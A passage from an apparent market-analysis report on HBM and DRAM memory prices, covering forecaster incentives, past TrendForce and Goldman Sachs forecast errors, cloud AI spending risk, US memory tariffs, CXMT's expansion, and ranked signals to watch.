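| TrendForce | Flat prices in late 2027, falling in 2028 | Sells market research and price data |
| Goldman Sachs | A strong 2027, caution about 2028 | Earns fees from investors and companies |
| C.J. Muse, Cantor | Shortage through 2030 | Works for a firm that earns fees from investors |

SK hynix has the most to gain if customers believe its forecast, because those who expect a long shortage are more willing to pay deposits and accept minimum prices. It also knows the most about its own orders and factories. Its heavy investment fits the forecast, although it told investors it could change the amount and timing.

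The research firms don't profit directly from high or low prices, but they sell research to memory buyers and sellers and get much of their information from both. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the makers' predictions. The difference is smaller than it appears, because TrendForce is forecasting prices while the makers are forecasting how long demand will exceed their supply.

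Sceptics worry mainly about 2028. Goldman Sachs has sharply cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK hynix, even though it thinks DRAM supply in 2027 could be the tightest in 15 years, according to headlines in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). TechInsights takes a middle position, expecting the industry's long-term operating margins to settle above the averages of past cycles, which could happen even after a large price fall.

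Investors in SK hynix don't seem to expect the boom to last either. In late October the shares cost 3.1 times the company's forecast earnings for 2027. At a 10% cost of capital, about four years of such earnings would justify that price, even if the company earned nothing afterwards. It will presumably earn something after 2030, so investors seem to expect profits to fall before then, or at least want to be paid for the risk.

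### Past forecasts

In July 2025 Goldman Sachs predicted that HBM prices would fall in 2026 for the first time. It expected Samsung to become a stronger competitor and Nvidia to gain bargaining power. HBM contract prices for 2026 did fall, so the prediction was right on that narrow point.

It missed the effect of conventional DRAM on HBM prices. As AI moved from training models to running them, cloud providers needed far more ordinary servers and bought many kinds of memory to fill them, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). The price of conventional DRAM then rose so far that makers could demand much more for HBM when the 2027 talks began. This was the main reason for the increase, and an analyst who looked only at HBM suppliers, customers and shipments would have missed it.

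TrendForce did not see the rise coming either. Its forecasts for a single quarter, the fourth quarter of 2025, changed like this:

| Forecast | Expected rise in conventional DRAM prices |
|---|---|
| Before late October 2025 | 8–13% |
| 29 October 2025 | 18–23% |
| Late November 2025 | 45–50% |

The first two forecasts come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) and the third from SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). By late November, two thirds of the way through the quarter, the expected increase was more than four times the one originally forecast. Prices then almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

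These errors were all in the same direction, because customers kept ordering more as prices rose. Forecasts can be just as wrong when prices fall and customers start using up their stocks. TrendForce's latest revision may be an early example. In July it expected prices to rise throughout 2027, but by late November it described a possible fall before the end of that year. A forecast for 2028 is much less certain than its quarterly detail suggests.

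### A cut in AI spending

The biggest threat to memory prices is a cut in AI spending. By the earlier estimate, eight cloud companies account for about half of world spending on memory. If they reduced their purchases by a quarter in 2028, total demand would fall by about 12%, which would almost close the gap between demand and supply in the middle case. If they also used up their stockpiles, supply would exceed demand.

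In the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud providers began reducing their 2027 purchases of server DRAM outside long-term agreements. North American cloud providers immediately bought what the Chinese companies gave up. TrendForce still lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1,153 billion, which would be 69% more than in 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

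For NAND flash, the new North American orders didn't make up for the Chinese cuts. TrendForce expects an oversupply of NAND and falling contract prices in 2027. Lower prices would relieve cloud providers' budgets a little. The forecast also shows how quickly a memory shortage can end when customers change their plans just as output is growing.

TrendForce gives several reasons for customers' greater caution. The results of the US midterm elections could slow data centre construction, and Nvidia might change how it helps finance smaller AI cloud companies. New US rules also restrict the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. None of these has yet reduced worldwide DRAM demand.

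### US memory tariffs

In September the Trump administration was preparing tariffs on imported memory to encourage production in the United States. The country has only one commercial memory factory, Micron's plant in Virginia, which makes older types of chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that foreign companies investing in American production could get some relief from the tariffs.

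A 25% tariff would add $267 to the price of a $1,066 HBM stack and about $2,100 to that of the eight stacks in an accelerator. While memory is scarce, American buyers would pay most of the tariff because makers could sell to someone else. In a glut, makers would probably have to pay more of it themselves to keep their customers.

A tariff on separate memory chips would miss much of the HBM that American cloud providers use, because it enters the country inside finished accelerators or servers. The tariff would also not add supply before the new American factories open. If customers rushed to import memory before a tariff took effect, they would push prices up at first and then buy less while they used up their stocks.

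### CXMT

CXMT is expanding towards 350,000 wafers a month, according to *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026). That would be about a sixth of the world's current DRAM wafer production. The company wants 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, but *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) reports that limited access to advanced machines is an obstacle.

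CXMT is more likely to affect HBM prices through conventional DRAM than by selling HBM. Another 50,000 wafers a month would raise the world total by about 2.5%. If CXMT used them for conventional DRAM and got as many bits from each wafer as its competitors do, the price of conventional DRAM would fall by about 12% at the higher price sensitivity. The lowest HBM price that makers should accept would fall by almost as much.

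CXMT's entry into HBM could have the opposite effect at first. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company plans to produce HBM3E although its yields are only 20–30%. If those yields are for finished stacks, CXMT would give up about nine bits of conventional DRAM for every bit of HBM, compared with three at the 78% yield in the earlier example. Moving wafers to HBM would then make conventional DRAM scarcer without adding much HBM.

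*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei ships accelerators with its own HBM but hasn't said who makes it. Even if yields improve, most Chinese HBM will probably go to Chinese accelerators for the next few years, so CXMT's ordinary DRAM is a bigger threat to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron than Chinese HBM is.

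### Signals to watch

The signals below are ranked by how useful they are likely to be for predicting HBM prices.

| Rank | Signal | Reading in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud providers' orders outside long-term agreements | Some Chinese buyers cutting, North American buyers adding |
| 2 | Stocks of server memory at customers and makers | No reliable public total |
| 3 | Contract prices for server DRAM | Still rising, more slowly |
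| 4 | HBM price talks for 2028 | Likely to begin in mid-2027 |
| 5 | Machine orders and clean-room openings | Rising, with Yongin due to open in February 2027 |
| 6 | Spot prices for consumer DRAM | Weak demand, buyers using up stocks |
| 7 | Makers' statements that they are sold out | SK hynix sold out through 2029 |

Orders outside agreements are the first to change because customers can revise them immediately. So far, other buyers have taken whatever supply the Chinese cloud providers gave up. If they stop doing so, prices could fall within a quarter or two, even while makers still report full order books.

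At the last two peaks, spot prices turned down more than six months before contract prices, but they rank low as a warning sign here because the spot market is mostly consumer memory. Phone and PC makers can stop buying while cloud providers still want all the server modules they can get. A fall in spot prices for server memory would be a much stronger warning.

Machine orders are the earliest sign of new supply. If DRAM makers fill their new clean rooms as quickly as they can in 2027, supply could grow faster than 25% a year from late 2028. If they leave some space empty, the shortage could last longer, but a later slump would probably be milder.
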